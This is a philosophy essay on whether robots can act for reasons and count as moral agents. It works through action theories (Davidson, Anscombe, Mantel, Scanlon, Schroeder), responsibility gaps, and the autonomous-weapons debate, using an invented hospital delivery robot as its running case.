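# Whether robots can act for reasons, and whether human-robot teams are the better unit of moral agency

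## Reasons, actions and moral agents

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is, roughly, someone who can do right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for it. Most adult humans are moral agents, while rocks, thermostats and newborn babies are not. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether robots can be. Much of the argument concerns the idea that moral agents act for reasons, which means they act in light of considerations such as that a friend needs help or that a promise is due. Several philosophers hold that no robot can do this. Some of their opponents reply that robots can, some that moral agency doesn't require it, and some that it is a mistake to consider the robot alone, because people build it, set its tasks and supervise it.

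The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines robots as physical machines that have sensors and exert force on the world through actuators such as grippers or wheels. This broad definition includes both a self-driving car and a factory arm that repeats one fixed script.

In an invented case somewhere between those two, a hospital robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre when it comes across a patient who has fallen in the corridor. It stops and calls for help, and the blood arrives late. A nurse monitors the robot and can stop it, the hospital sets its tasks, and its manufacturer updates its software.

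### Why did the robot stop?

Asked why a robot stopped, someone could answer that a patient was lying on the floor and needed help. An engineer could answer that the camera registered a human shape near the ground and that the software brakes for such shapes. Both answers can be true, because "why?" can mean several different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three: what favours an action, what consideration the agent acted on, and what explains the action.

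A normative reason to do something is a consideration that counts in favour of doing it, whether or not anyone acts on it. Normative reasons can conflict. The fallen patient's need was a reason to stop, and the surgical patient's need for blood was a reason to keep going. What ought to have happened depends on whether one reason outweighs the other.

A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts, and an agent who acts on one acts for a reason. The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If this is also what moves her, it is her motivating reason too. But she might instead introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She would then deserve much less credit, even though children would benefit just as much.

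An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, including facts that no agent considered. It can differ from a motivating reason, which is what moves an agent to act. In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, but the fact that he believes in it is what explains the killing. The explanatory sense also applies well beyond human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mentions a usage on which anything that helps explain something counts as an explanatory reason, so even a landslide has them.

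"The robot stopped for a reason" is therefore ambiguous, and its readings are easy to confuse. The stop has many explanatory reasons, such as the camera image, the braking rule, and perhaps a recent update that made the robot brake for smaller shapes. The dispute is over whether the robot also had a motivating reason.

If the shape on the floor had been a heap of linen, a human porter who stopped for it would have acted on a falsehood, as Othello did. We could still state the consideration that moved him, namely that someone had fallen. The robot might also have stopped, because its software misclassified the heap. Whether the robot had a reason of its own, or the misclassification is the full explanation, depends on what acting for a reason requires, and theories differ on that. The robot's goal of delivering blood doesn't settle the question, because on the encyclopedia's usage a goal,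 such as growing vegetables or becoming rich, isn't a motivating reason. A goal is what the agent is trying to achieve, not a consideration the agent acts in light of.

The robot may not even have had a normative reason to stop. Some philosophers hold that a fact can be a normative reason for someone only if it can move them to act. If they are right, and no consideration can move a robot in the relevant way, then the patient's fall was a reason for the nurse, the hospital and the maker to have the robot stop, but not a reason for the robot itself to stop.

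### Agents, minimal agents and moral agents

An agent is something that acts rather than merely behaves. Philosophers disagree about how much that takes. Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that on some minimal views, bacteria and simple programs that learn by trial and reward count as agents. Here, a minimal agent is something that pursues goals using representations of its surroundings but can't fittingly be held responsible. A dog is a plausible example, and so is the delivery robot, assuming that it keeps a map of the hospital and finds another route when a ward is closed.

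"Moral agent" is harder to define. Semler collects definitions from the literature and finds that they pick out different things: beings from whom we expect moral conduct, beings with obligations, beings who act competently in moral matters, and beings open to praise and blame. A being may fit one of these definitions but not another. For robots, the most important distinction is between doing right or wrong and being responsible for it. One could think that the robot did the wrong thing by stopping, as one might think of a small child, and still find it absurd to blame the robot. "Moral agent" normally means an agent whose conduct can be morally right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for it. Some authors mean only one of these, so it is important to notice which.

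James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), classified machines more finely. Ethical impact agents are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will, as normal adult humans do. The delivery robot is at least an impact agent, and is also an implicit one if its designers made it stop for people on the floor as a safety measure. It would be an explicit one only if it could weigh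 the needs of the fallen patient against those of the patient in theatre. Moor thinks explicit agents could act *from* ethical principles and not just in accordance with them, so on his view a machine could come close to acting for moral reasons without being a full ethical agent.

### The argument against robot moral agency

The argument that gives reasons their importance here is short:

1. Only beings that can act for reasons are moral agents.
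2. Robots cannot act for reasons.
3. So robots are not moral agents.

The conclusion follows if "act for reasons" means the same thing in both premises. It has to mean acting on motivating reasons. In the explanatory sense, the second premise would be false because everything a robot does has an explanation, and the first premise would exclude nothing.

Some critics claim only that robots cannot act for certain kinds of reasons. According to the abstract of *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that such weapons cannot act for the "right" reasons. A robot that could return to its dock for the reason that its battery was low, but could never act for a moral reason, would refute the second premise as written. It would not refute a closely related argument based on the narrower claim. The word "cannot"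 also matters. Examining the machines now in hospitals could show at most that robots *do not* act for reasons. Showing that no robot ever could requires a claim about what robots are.

There are three ways to respond. One can deny the first premise and say that a being may do right and wrong, or even bear responsibility, without acting for reasons. This is harder for anyone who starts from Semler's definition of a moral agent as, roughly, an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible, because that definition contains the first premise. One can deny the second premise and say that a suitably organised machine does act for reasons. Or one can accept the conclusion, which leaves the practical problem of who is morally responsible for the late blood if the robot isn't.

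### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the practical problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, meaning that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. This principle gives clear results for ordinary machines. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating instructions, whether written or merely understood, mark the boundary between the user's control and the manufacturer's.

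Matthias thinks that machines that keep learning during use disrupt this arrangement. In one of his cases, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had changed its own parameters since installation, and the manufacturer could no longer predict what it would do. The error isn't evidence of a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error will make errors as it learns. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

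A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone *ought* to be responsible but no one fittingly can be. Not every harm without a culprit is a gap. When a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, Matthias says, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes a case where it is hard to deny that someone ought to be responsible. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow writes that a human who did this would immediately be charged with a war crime.

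Sparrow then considers who could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out. That would be enough to make the officer responsible if the aircraft were like long-range artillery, but Sparrow thinks it becomes less like artillery as it chooses more of its own targets. The machine itself can't be responsible unless we could punish it, and we could punish it only if it could suffer in a way that we found morally compelling. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical to deploy such weapons.

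The step about the officer is the weakest. An officer who knows that the machine may choose badly, and sends it anyway, controls whether anyone faces that danger. Sparrow replies that choosing a target is more than being unpredictable, but he concedes that what the "more" consists in "must remain somewhat mysterious".

Sparrow's responsibility gap doesn't depend on the premise that robots cannot act for reasons. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and argues that it isn't responsible because we cannot punish it. Showing that robots can act for reasons would therefore strengthen the case that they can do right and wrong, but wouldn't be enough to make them responsible for what they do. Königs, quoted in Champagne (2025), describes the resulting position as one in which the machine's autonomy cancels people's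 responsibility, but the machine isn't "agent-like" enough to bear any itself. Sparrow compares this to the case of child soldiers, who choose what they do but lack the understanding that would make them fully answerable for it.

Whether the hospital case contains a responsibility gap depends on how the robot came to stop. If engineers wrote a fixed rule to stop for anyone on the floor, and the hospital approved it, Matthias's ordinary scheme applies and responsibility is fairly easy to assign. If the robot learned over months in those corridors when to stop and when to steer round, his worry applies. The nurse's power to intervene only partly resolves it. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may have the final decision and still depend on the computer's judgement. A nurse who sees the corridor only through the robot's reports is in much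 the same position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes that there can be a gap in credit as well as in blame. If the fallen patient survives because the robot stopped, it isn't obvious who deserves the credit.

### Three things "the team is the unit" can mean

Because so many people are involved with the robot, one might ask about the human-robot team instead of the robot alone. Such a team consists of one or more people and one or more robots whose activity serves a common task. Calling the team the unit of moral agency can mean three different things.

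Describing a human and a robot as a team can mean that the robot and its supervisor act together. The robot pursues its goals under rules and under a person who can stop it or take over, and the nurse and robot make the delivery jointly rather than acting side by side. The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes that we understand such cases as collaborations under human supervision and authority. People are then responsible, but the robot must still be at least a minimal agent. It may need to be more than that. If acting together requires a shared intention, anyone who doubts that robots act for reasons has grounds to doubt that a robot can be a partner.

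Alternatively, the team could itself be an agent. Many philosophers think that some organised groups have beliefs, goals and decisions of their own. Semler notes that theories of group moral agency often treat corporations as moral agents without supposing that corporations are conscious, though she adds that their members are. A group agent with both human and machine members would be a hybrid agent, and people could then blame it as well as its members. The organisation would have to act for reasons, but the robot wouldn't have to do so by itself, any more than a firm's accounting software does. One nurse and one robot on an afternoon shift look like poor candidates for this kind of agency, but a whole delivery service with procedures for setting priorities and reviewing what went wrong looks more promising.

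The remaining proposal doesn't require any new agent. It holds that the human-machine system must be reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons and behave differently when the reasons differ. One can test for this by varying the case. If a doctor is already kneeling beside the fallen patient, does the blood move on? If the theatre phones to say that the surgical patient is bleeding badly, does the nurse send the robot round or find a porter? Even if the robot can't tell these situations apart, the system can still respond to the difference if the nurse can tell and can act in time. A hospital could pass this test with a robot that acts for no reasons at all, and could fail it with a nurse and a robot that work together smoothly every day if the theatre can't reach either of them.

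## What it takes to act for a reason

A person can act in accordance with a reason without acting for that reason. In Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else. Fairness is a reason to do this, but he does it because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. Someone watching him at the till couldn't tell which reason he was acting for, because a shopkeeper who cared about fairness would charge the same price.

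The delivery robot is harder to classify than the shopkeeper, who clearly acts for some reason, even if it isn't clear which. The fallen patient's need is a reason to stop, and the robot does stop beside the patient, but so would a robot whose battery happened to die at that spot. It isn't clear that the delivery robot acts for any reason at all.

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes explanatory reasons, which are the reasons *why* we act, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons *for which* we act. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping is a reason why he missed it but not a reason for which he missed it, since he didn't consider the fact and decide to stay away. But if he goes to his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, oversleeping is a reason for which he goes. Sandis asks whether a robot can act on considerations that it takes to favour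 its action. He thinks this matters because, if machines are going to make important decisions for us, they should make them for reasons.

The phrase "takes to favour" implies that an agent needs some view about which considerations favour which actions. Some philosophers think that acting for a reason requires much less.

Most of these philosophers had adult humans in mind, so it helps to test their accounts on simpler cases too. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 18 degrees. A dog whose owner has broken a leg on a walk runs home and barks until someone follows it. An eighteen-month-old sees her father drop a clothes peg out of his reach and brings it to him. Suppose also that the delivery robot has more than a map and a braking reflex. Its goals include getting the blood to the operating theatre and not leaving an injured person unattended, and its planner compares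 the options and picks stopping. Except for some remarks about animals, which are the philosophers' own, the verdicts below come from applying each philosopher's conditions to these cases.

### A belief and a desire that cause the action

The standard account today goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", an essay of 1963 in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Whenever someone acts for a reason, Davidson thinks, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, and she believes that her action is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term, which covers passing whims as well as moral views and lifelong goals. He calls the attitude and the belief together the *primary reason*, and gives two conditions:

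1. Something is a primary reason for an action, under a given description, only if it consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that the action, under that description, has the property.
2. The primary reason for an action is its cause.

The words "under a given description" are there because one action can have many descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home, all in a single action. His wish to turn on the light was his reason for flipping the switch, but it wasn't a reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, stopping for the patient and delaying the blood may be one event, and a reason for the first needn't be a reason for the second.

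The second condition deals with the shopkeeper. Suppose he does care about fairness and believes that his prices are fair. He then has two primary reasons available, and the first condition doesn't settle which one he acted on. Davidson's example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will do it. All of this could be true even if he exercises for some other reason. Saying that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight adds a further claim, which Davidson thinks is causal. He challenges opponents to explain that "because" in some other way.

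Davidson doesn't think this requires any psychological laws. We can know that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law has to cover the case, but according to him it may be neurological, chemical or physical, and needn't be stated in terms of reasons. A full physical explanation of why a human porter stopped wouldn't show that he had no reason to stop. Likewise, even if circuits and code fully explain why the robot stopped, that doesn't by itself show that it didn't stop for a reason.

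The thermostat fails Davidson's conditions. He contrasts desires with simple dispositions such as solubility, which we define by a single test. A desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions other than the one we are trying to explain, whereas the thermostat's "desire" for warmth is just its tendency to close a switch. The dog and the toddler seem to pass, since we naturally say that the dog wants someone to come and believes that barking will bring them. Davidson would have objected, because he later argued that creatures without language have no beliefs. The robot passes if its map and goals amount to beliefs and pro attitudes, which functionalists about the mind could accept.

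### When the cause takes the wrong route

Davidson knew that his two conditions weren't sufficient, and in a 1973 essay he gave the example that made the problem famous. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The belief and the want unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. He had a reason to let go, and it caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go *for* that reason, or even intentionally.

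Philosophers call these cases deviant, or wayward, causal chains. A chain can also go astray outside the agent's body. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed to exclude such cases by requiring that events roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning, and the gunman's reasoning didn't include a stampede. Davidson isn't sure that this works even for the pigs, and he thinks that it can't deal with the climber, whose chain goes wrong before he does anything. One could also require that the belief and the want first cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold, but this new want could unnerve him just as well.

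This is a serious problem for defining acting for a reason in causal terms. The definition has to say that the belief and desire cause the action in the right way. If "the right way" just means whichever way counts as acting for the reason, the definition is circular. Davidson wrote that he "despair[s] of spelling out" what the right way is. He still thought that reasons are causes, but gave up on turning this into a complete analysis.

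A robot could have a deviant causal chain too. Suppose the image of the fallen patient reaches the planner, and the extra computation draws so much current that the motors cut out. The robot's goal and its representation of the patient together make it stop, but only in the way the climber's thoughts make him let go. Engineers could probably trace this route in more detail than anyone could trace the climber's nerves, but that wouldn't tell them which routes count as acting for a reason. They would call the power cut a malfunction because they know what the designers intended, and it is doubtful that a designer's intention can make something the *robot's* reason.

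One response appeals to the agent's competence. Mantel's *Acting for reasons, apt action, and knowledge* (2013) borrows Ernest Sosa's notion of an apt performance. An archer's shot is apt if it hits the target because of her skill, not because a gust of wind corrected a bad shot. Mantel argues that, likewise, someone acts for a normative reason when her action accords with it because she is competent at acting in accordance with such reasons. Field (2019), reviewing Mantel's later book, *Determined by Reasons*, quotes the condition that the action "manifests the agent's normative competence with respect to that reason".

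Mantel divides this competence into three parts. The agent reliably forms true beliefs about the relevant kind of fact, such as that someone has fallen. She also reliably becomes motivated to do what such facts favour, and reliably does what she is motivated to do. The climber's slip doesn't manifest these abilities working together, so it doesn't count as acting for a reason. According to a review of *Determined by Reasons*, Mantel thinks an account on which beliefs and desires simply cause the action can't solve the problem.

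It isn't obvious that hers does, because we still need to know when an action manifests a competence and when it merely results from one. That looks a lot like asking when a cause works in the right way. Her account is also narrower than Davidson's, because it concerns only normative reasons. It doesn't cover the porter who stops for a heap of linen, since nobody has fallen.

Mantel can exclude the thermostat, even though it responds very reliably to cold rooms, because the competence she describes works through belief and motivation. The dog and the toddler could be competent at responding to simple reasons, such as that someone needs help. So could the robot, if it has the right sort of states, and it might be much more reliable than the toddler.

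### An answer to "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe thought the search for the right causal route was hopeless. She wrote in reply to Davidson that whatever causal connection someone found, "we could always still ask" whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end. Her *Intention* (1957) had already given a different account, which starts from how we talk to each other about what we are doing. It defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A positive answer to the question in this sense gives a reason for acting, according to a passage quoted in O'Brien's *Actions and questions*.

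The definition depends on understanding that sense of "Why?", and Anscombe warns of the risk of circularity. She therefore works out when the question *doesn't* apply. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of a man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer. Asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only say that he didn't know he was. He is intentionally spraying the lawn, but he isn't intentionally spraying grass killer on it. The question also doesn't apply when the movement is involuntary, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives as one falls asleep, or when the answer gives only evidence or a cause.

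However, "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer to "Why did you do that?" Anscombe compares it to answering "None" when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. Singh concludes that, on her view, anyone who acts for a reason acts intentionally, but people can also act intentionally for no reason.

On Singh's reading, a consideration becomes an agent's reason when she represents it as related to her action in a way that makes sense of the action from her point of view. Suppose someone waves to get your attention. Davidson would say that a desire to get your attention, and a belief that waving will do it, cause the wave. Anscombe would say that in waving, the person understands herself as getting your attention, and that this understanding is part of what makes the movement the action it is, rather than a separate event that sets the arm moving.

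The same structure can have many steps. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to refill a house's water supply, and refills the supply to poison the people inside. Each step is his reason for the one before. On this view, the reason is part of the action, so there is no causal chain between them that could go wrong. But Singh notes the philosopher Sarah Paul's argument that non-causal accounts face a version of the same problem.

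Anscombe's account also implies that people can't be wrong about their own reasons, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner could be mistaken about which motive made him do it. On Anscombe's view, as Singh reconstructs it, a hidden motive might be a cause of the poisoning, but it couldn't be the poisoner's reason, and not even psychoanalysis could show that it was. Singh points out that this view conflicts with a common reading of psychological experiments in which people seem to make up explanations for what they did. On Anscombe's view, whatever an engineer finds in the logs to explain the robot's stop is only a cause, unless the robot itself understood its stop that way.

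Anscombe accepts that animals have intentions, although they can't answer questions. Aucouturier (2021), in *Emotions, intentions and their expressions*, quotes her as writing that we "certainly ascribe intention to animals", because we describe them as doing one thing in doing another. For example, we say that a cat is stalking a bird in crouching and slinking along. But Anscombe thinks the cat can't *express* an intention, because that takes words or other conventional signs. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* (2017) reports that Martin Gustafsson reads her as recognising different kinds of intention in humans and animals, with only the human kind having this connection with language.

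So the dog has an intention when it runs for help. Whether it also has a reason is less clear, because it can't say why it is running, and it is hard to tell what it understands itself as doing. The toddler is in much the same position until she can talk. The robot fits the form of description, since it is bringing blood to theatre in rolling down the corridor. But one could equally say that a thermostat is warming the room in closing a switch, so fitting that form can't be enough for acting for a reason. Anscombe contrasts a stove's burning with a man's paying his gas bill, and remarks that the man's "doing" appears much more complex.

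### What the agent sees in the action

Davidson and Anscombe agree that someone who acts for a reason sees some appeal in the action. Davidson doesn't require her to believe the action is worth doing. He says a man could have a yen to drink a can of paint and never believe it was worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. The yen is still a pro attitude, so it can be part of his reason.

T. M. Scanlon sets a stricter requirement in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He treats the idea of a reason as basic and explains it only as a consideration that counts in favour of something. On his account, to act for a reason is to take some consideration to count in favour of the action, and to act on it as such. Someone with an urge to drink paint would act for a reason only if he saw something in favour of drinking it, such as that it might taste good.

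In his later work Scanlon also holds that truths about reasons don't reduce to truths about physical objects, causes and effects, as a review of *Being Realistic About Reasons* explains. This makes his condition hard for a robot to meet. The robot may represent the patient, the corridor and the blood accurately, but it also has to grasp that the patient's fall *counts in favour* of stopping. Someone could reply that the planner grasps this when it gives the fall a certain weight. Scanlon's followers and the robot's defenders would mainly disagree about whether a weight in a calculation can be a judgement about what is worth doing.

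The dog seems to fail as well. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes agents that use information intelligently but care only about the outcome from agents who are aware of their reasons *as* reasons, where this awareness is part of what causes them to act. The dog wants someone to come, but it needn't care whether barking is a reasonable way to achieve that. The same is probably true of an eighteen-month-old with a clothes peg.

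Mark Schroeder's account in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) is easier for both of them to satisfy. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, because it helps explain why going would promote something Ronnie desires. Schroeder also thinks that having a desire is partly a matter of attention. Considerations about how to get what you want seem salient to you, and this tends to prompt you to act. Ronnie acts for a reason when the prospect of dancing seems salient to him in this way and moves him to go. He doesn't also have to think that the dancing counts in favour of going.

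Critics of robot moral agency have drawn on both Scanlon and Schroeder, but the two accounts don't set equally hard tests for robots. If a consideration is salient whenever it captures attention and redirects behaviour, the dog passes easily, and the robot may pass too, because its planner flags the patient and reorders its options. If a salient consideration must feel pressing, the robot passes only if it feels anything. Schroeder's definition is about dispositions and doesn't mention feeling, but the stronger sense is a natural reading of the word "strike", and critics of robot moral agency need that reading.

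Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a reason is. Davidson's reasons are mental states. The philosophers whom *Can affordances be reasons?* (2023) classes as factualists think that reasons are facts, such as the fact that there is something to drink in the fridge. Factualism does little to show that robots can act for reasons. The patient has fallen whether or not the robot has a mind, but the robot would still have to act in light of that fact. A plank that fell and blocked the corridor wouldn't be acting in light of it.

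### Where the verdicts split

| Account | Thermostat | Dog | Toddler | Delivery robot | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: a belief and a pro attitude that cause the action in the right way | No | Yes, unless belief needs language | Yes, with the same proviso | Yes, if its map and goals are beliefs and pro attitudes | Causal role |
| Mantel: a competence to do what the reason favours | No | Perhaps, for simple reasons | Yes, for simple reasons | Perhaps, if it has beliefs and motivation | Causal role |
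| Anscombe: a consideration that makes sense of the action to the agent and answers "Why?" | No | Has intentions; reasons unclear | Unclear until she can talk | Only if it understands what it is doing | Language and self-understanding |
| Scanlon: taking a consideration to count in favour | No | Probably not | Probably not yet | Only if it can judge that one thing favours another | Judgement |
| Schroeder: a consideration about getting what one wants is salient and moves one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has desires and salience needn't be felt | Causal role, or consciousness |

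A thermostat doesn't act for reasons on any of these accounts, so anyone who thinks a robot does has to identify something the robot has and a thermostat lacks. Reliably doing the right thing in the right conditions isn't enough, because a thermostat does that too.

The toddler is a problem for the stricter accounts. Her reason for bringing the peg seems to be that her father had dropped it. If Scanlon's condition excludes her, perhaps it describes reflecting on reasons rather than acting for them. A defender could answer that she is only beginning to act for reasons, and that we describe her as acting for them partly because we expect her to grow into it. But then an agent can fail the condition and still be helpful and purposeful, so it would matter less if the robot failed it too.

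None of the five accounts lists consciousness as a condition. It matters only if belief, judgement, self-understanding or salience requires it, which would need a separate argument. The distinction between consciousness and judgement is important because one can occur without the other. The dog presumably feels something as it runs home, but it probably doesn't judge that anything is a reason for doing so. A future robot might compare considerations in sophisticated ways and feel nothing. Critics who argue that robots can't judge therefore have to explain why such comparisons aren't judgements. If their objection is instead that robots aren't conscious, they can accept that the comparisons are judgements, but they have to explain why acting for a reason also takes consciousness.

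On Davidson's and Mantel's accounts, whether a robot acts for reasons depends on what states it has and how they produce its behaviour. A critic who relies only on this causal role could show that today's delivery robot doesn't act for reasons, but engineers can change both the states and how they produce behaviour. To show that no robot could ever act for reasons, the critic would also need an argument that nothing engineers build can have a belief or a desire.

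## The argument that robots cannot act for reasons

The best-known argument that machines can't act for reasons comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, uses the US Department of Defense's definition of such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many objections to these weapons either depend on defects that engineers might repair, such as poor target recognition, or apply equally to machines that most people welcome. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that would hold however good the technology becomes and would count against weapons without also ruling out driverless cars.

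One argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules that a machine could follow. The other is that a machine can't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.

### Rules and moral judgement

John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), lays out the objection about rules like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
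2. Moral judgement isn't codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

Moral judgement is codifiable if someone could write down a complete list of principles that captures it. John McDowell denied that it is codifiable in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He thought that however subtle the list, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. Suppose a hospital tells its delivery robot to stop for anyone on the floor. The robot will stop for an electrician kneeling at a socket, and for a patient whom two doctors are already treating. The hospital can add an exception for each, but if McDowell is right, no list of exceptions will be complete.

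Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that general principles play no part in moral judgement, which always concerns the particulars of a case. The objection doesn't depend on such a radical view. As Purves and colleagues point out in their notes, many philosophers who believe in moral principles think people need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, accepted that rules of conduct always have exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that our duties often conflict, and that we can then only study the situation until we form an opinion about which duty matters more. If that is right, giving a machine the correct principles wouldn't give it the judgement to apply them.

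Purves and colleagues don't settle what moral judgement requires. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's views about particular cases until they fit together, but they think a programmed computer could have none of these. They draw on Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

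The first premise is doubtful for machines that learn. Danaher objects that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from many sample cases, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* likewise treats the idea that robots follow pre-programmed rules as outdated. The hospital could collect thousands of recordings from its corridors and have an experienced nurse mark whether the robot should have stopped in each one. Training would then adjust the settings of a neural network until its answers matched hers. Nobody would need to write down the nurse's principles, and she wouldn't need to have any. If Dancy is right that good judgement works without principles, learning from cases looks like a more promising way to imitate it than writing rules.

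One could reply that the trained network is still a computer carrying out instructions, so its training has codified the nurse's judgement, but this uses "codifiable" in a different sense from McDowell's. He argued against the idea that someone could state a moral outlook as a set of rules and then apply them mechanically. That leaves open whether a mathematical function with millions of parameters, which nobody could read as a set of principles, could give the same verdicts as a good person. Someone who denies that it could needs a new argument, and also has to explain how a human brain reaches those verdicts.

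Learning answers only part of McDowell's worry. The network might match the nurse's judgments on every recording and still badly misjudge an unfamiliar situation, such as a visitor lying on the floor in protest. But people misjudge unfamiliar situations too. How often each does so is an empirical question, and Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that didn't depend on one.

Purves and colleagues accept that their claims about morality and machines could be false, but argue that, if true, they hold for future AI "into perpetuity". Danaher agrees but finds this little comfort, since both claims rest on very uncertain metaphysics. A computer might also emulate a human brain in detail, which would bypass the need for principles. Purves and colleagues reply in a note that only a small minority are confident about this prospect. This gives little support to a claim about every possible machine,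 though it may be a fair report of opinion.

The weapons they describe have narrow abilities and can't diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass as human in conversation. It is easy to believe that such a weapon has no moral judgement. Language models can now do both tasks to some extent, so a robot controlled by one doesn't fit the description. Anyone who extends the argument to such a robot can't rely on how implausible moral judgement seemed in the narrower machine.

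Suppose, finally, that the network matches the nurse's judgements in every case, even unfamiliar ones. A critic could still say that it only predicts her judgements and makes none of its own. That may be true, but the complaint is about how the network reaches its correct answers, which is the subject of the other objection, and not about whether morality fits into rules.

### Right targets, but not for the right reasons

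Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake that a weapon could make: empirical mistakes, such as taking a farmer's spade for a rifle; practical mistakes, such as firing too late; and moral mistakes, in which it fails to let the right moral judgements guide what it does. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers.

This concession creates a problem for them, which Danaher illustrates with invented numbers. A soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, so he selects the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine has no moral judgement but selects the wrong target only 5% of the time. It is hard to insist on sending the soldier when that would cause many more wrongful deaths.

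The objection about reasons is supposed to have force even here. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, presents it as applying even to weapons whose moral decisions are as good as those of humans, though he thinks the argument is unsound. One can reconstruct it in six steps:

1. To act for a reason, one must have certain attitudes: either a suitable belief and desire, or the attitude of taking something to be a reason.
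2. Machines can't have these attitudes.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't act for any reason, and therefore can't act for the right reasons.
4. Anything that decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
5. An autonomous weapon decides to kill.
6. So there is a serious moral objection to deploying an autonomous weapon, even if it always attacks the right targets.

Steps 1 to 3 are about robots in general, so they would also apply to the delivery robot. They supply the premise that critics of robot moral agency need. Steps 4 to 6 are about what people may do with a machine that does not act for reasons, so someone could accept that robots never act for reasons and still see nothing wrong with using them.

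### Can a machine take something as a reason?

The first premise is broad enough to cover Davidson's account as well as Scanlon's and Schroeder's. This makes the second premise harder to defend, because a machine would have to lack the attitudes that each account describes. Purves and colleagues say that AI cannot have Scanlon's belief-like attitudes about what counts as a reason. They say it also cannot hold a consideration before its mind, which Schroeder's account seems to require.

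They support the second premise by arguing that a machine does what its programming makes it do. We can explain a chess computer's moves by its program without mentioning wants, even though we might say that it "wants" to win. They explicitly disagree with Sparrow, who assumed that advanced weapons would have beliefs, desires and values in at least a loose sense.

This reasoning may wrongly imply that people cannot act for reasons either, since a porter can have beliefs and reasons even if his nerve cells fully explain his movements. Purves and colleagues need to identify something that people's attitudes have and a machine's states must lack. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, but they would still have to connect it with acting for a reason.

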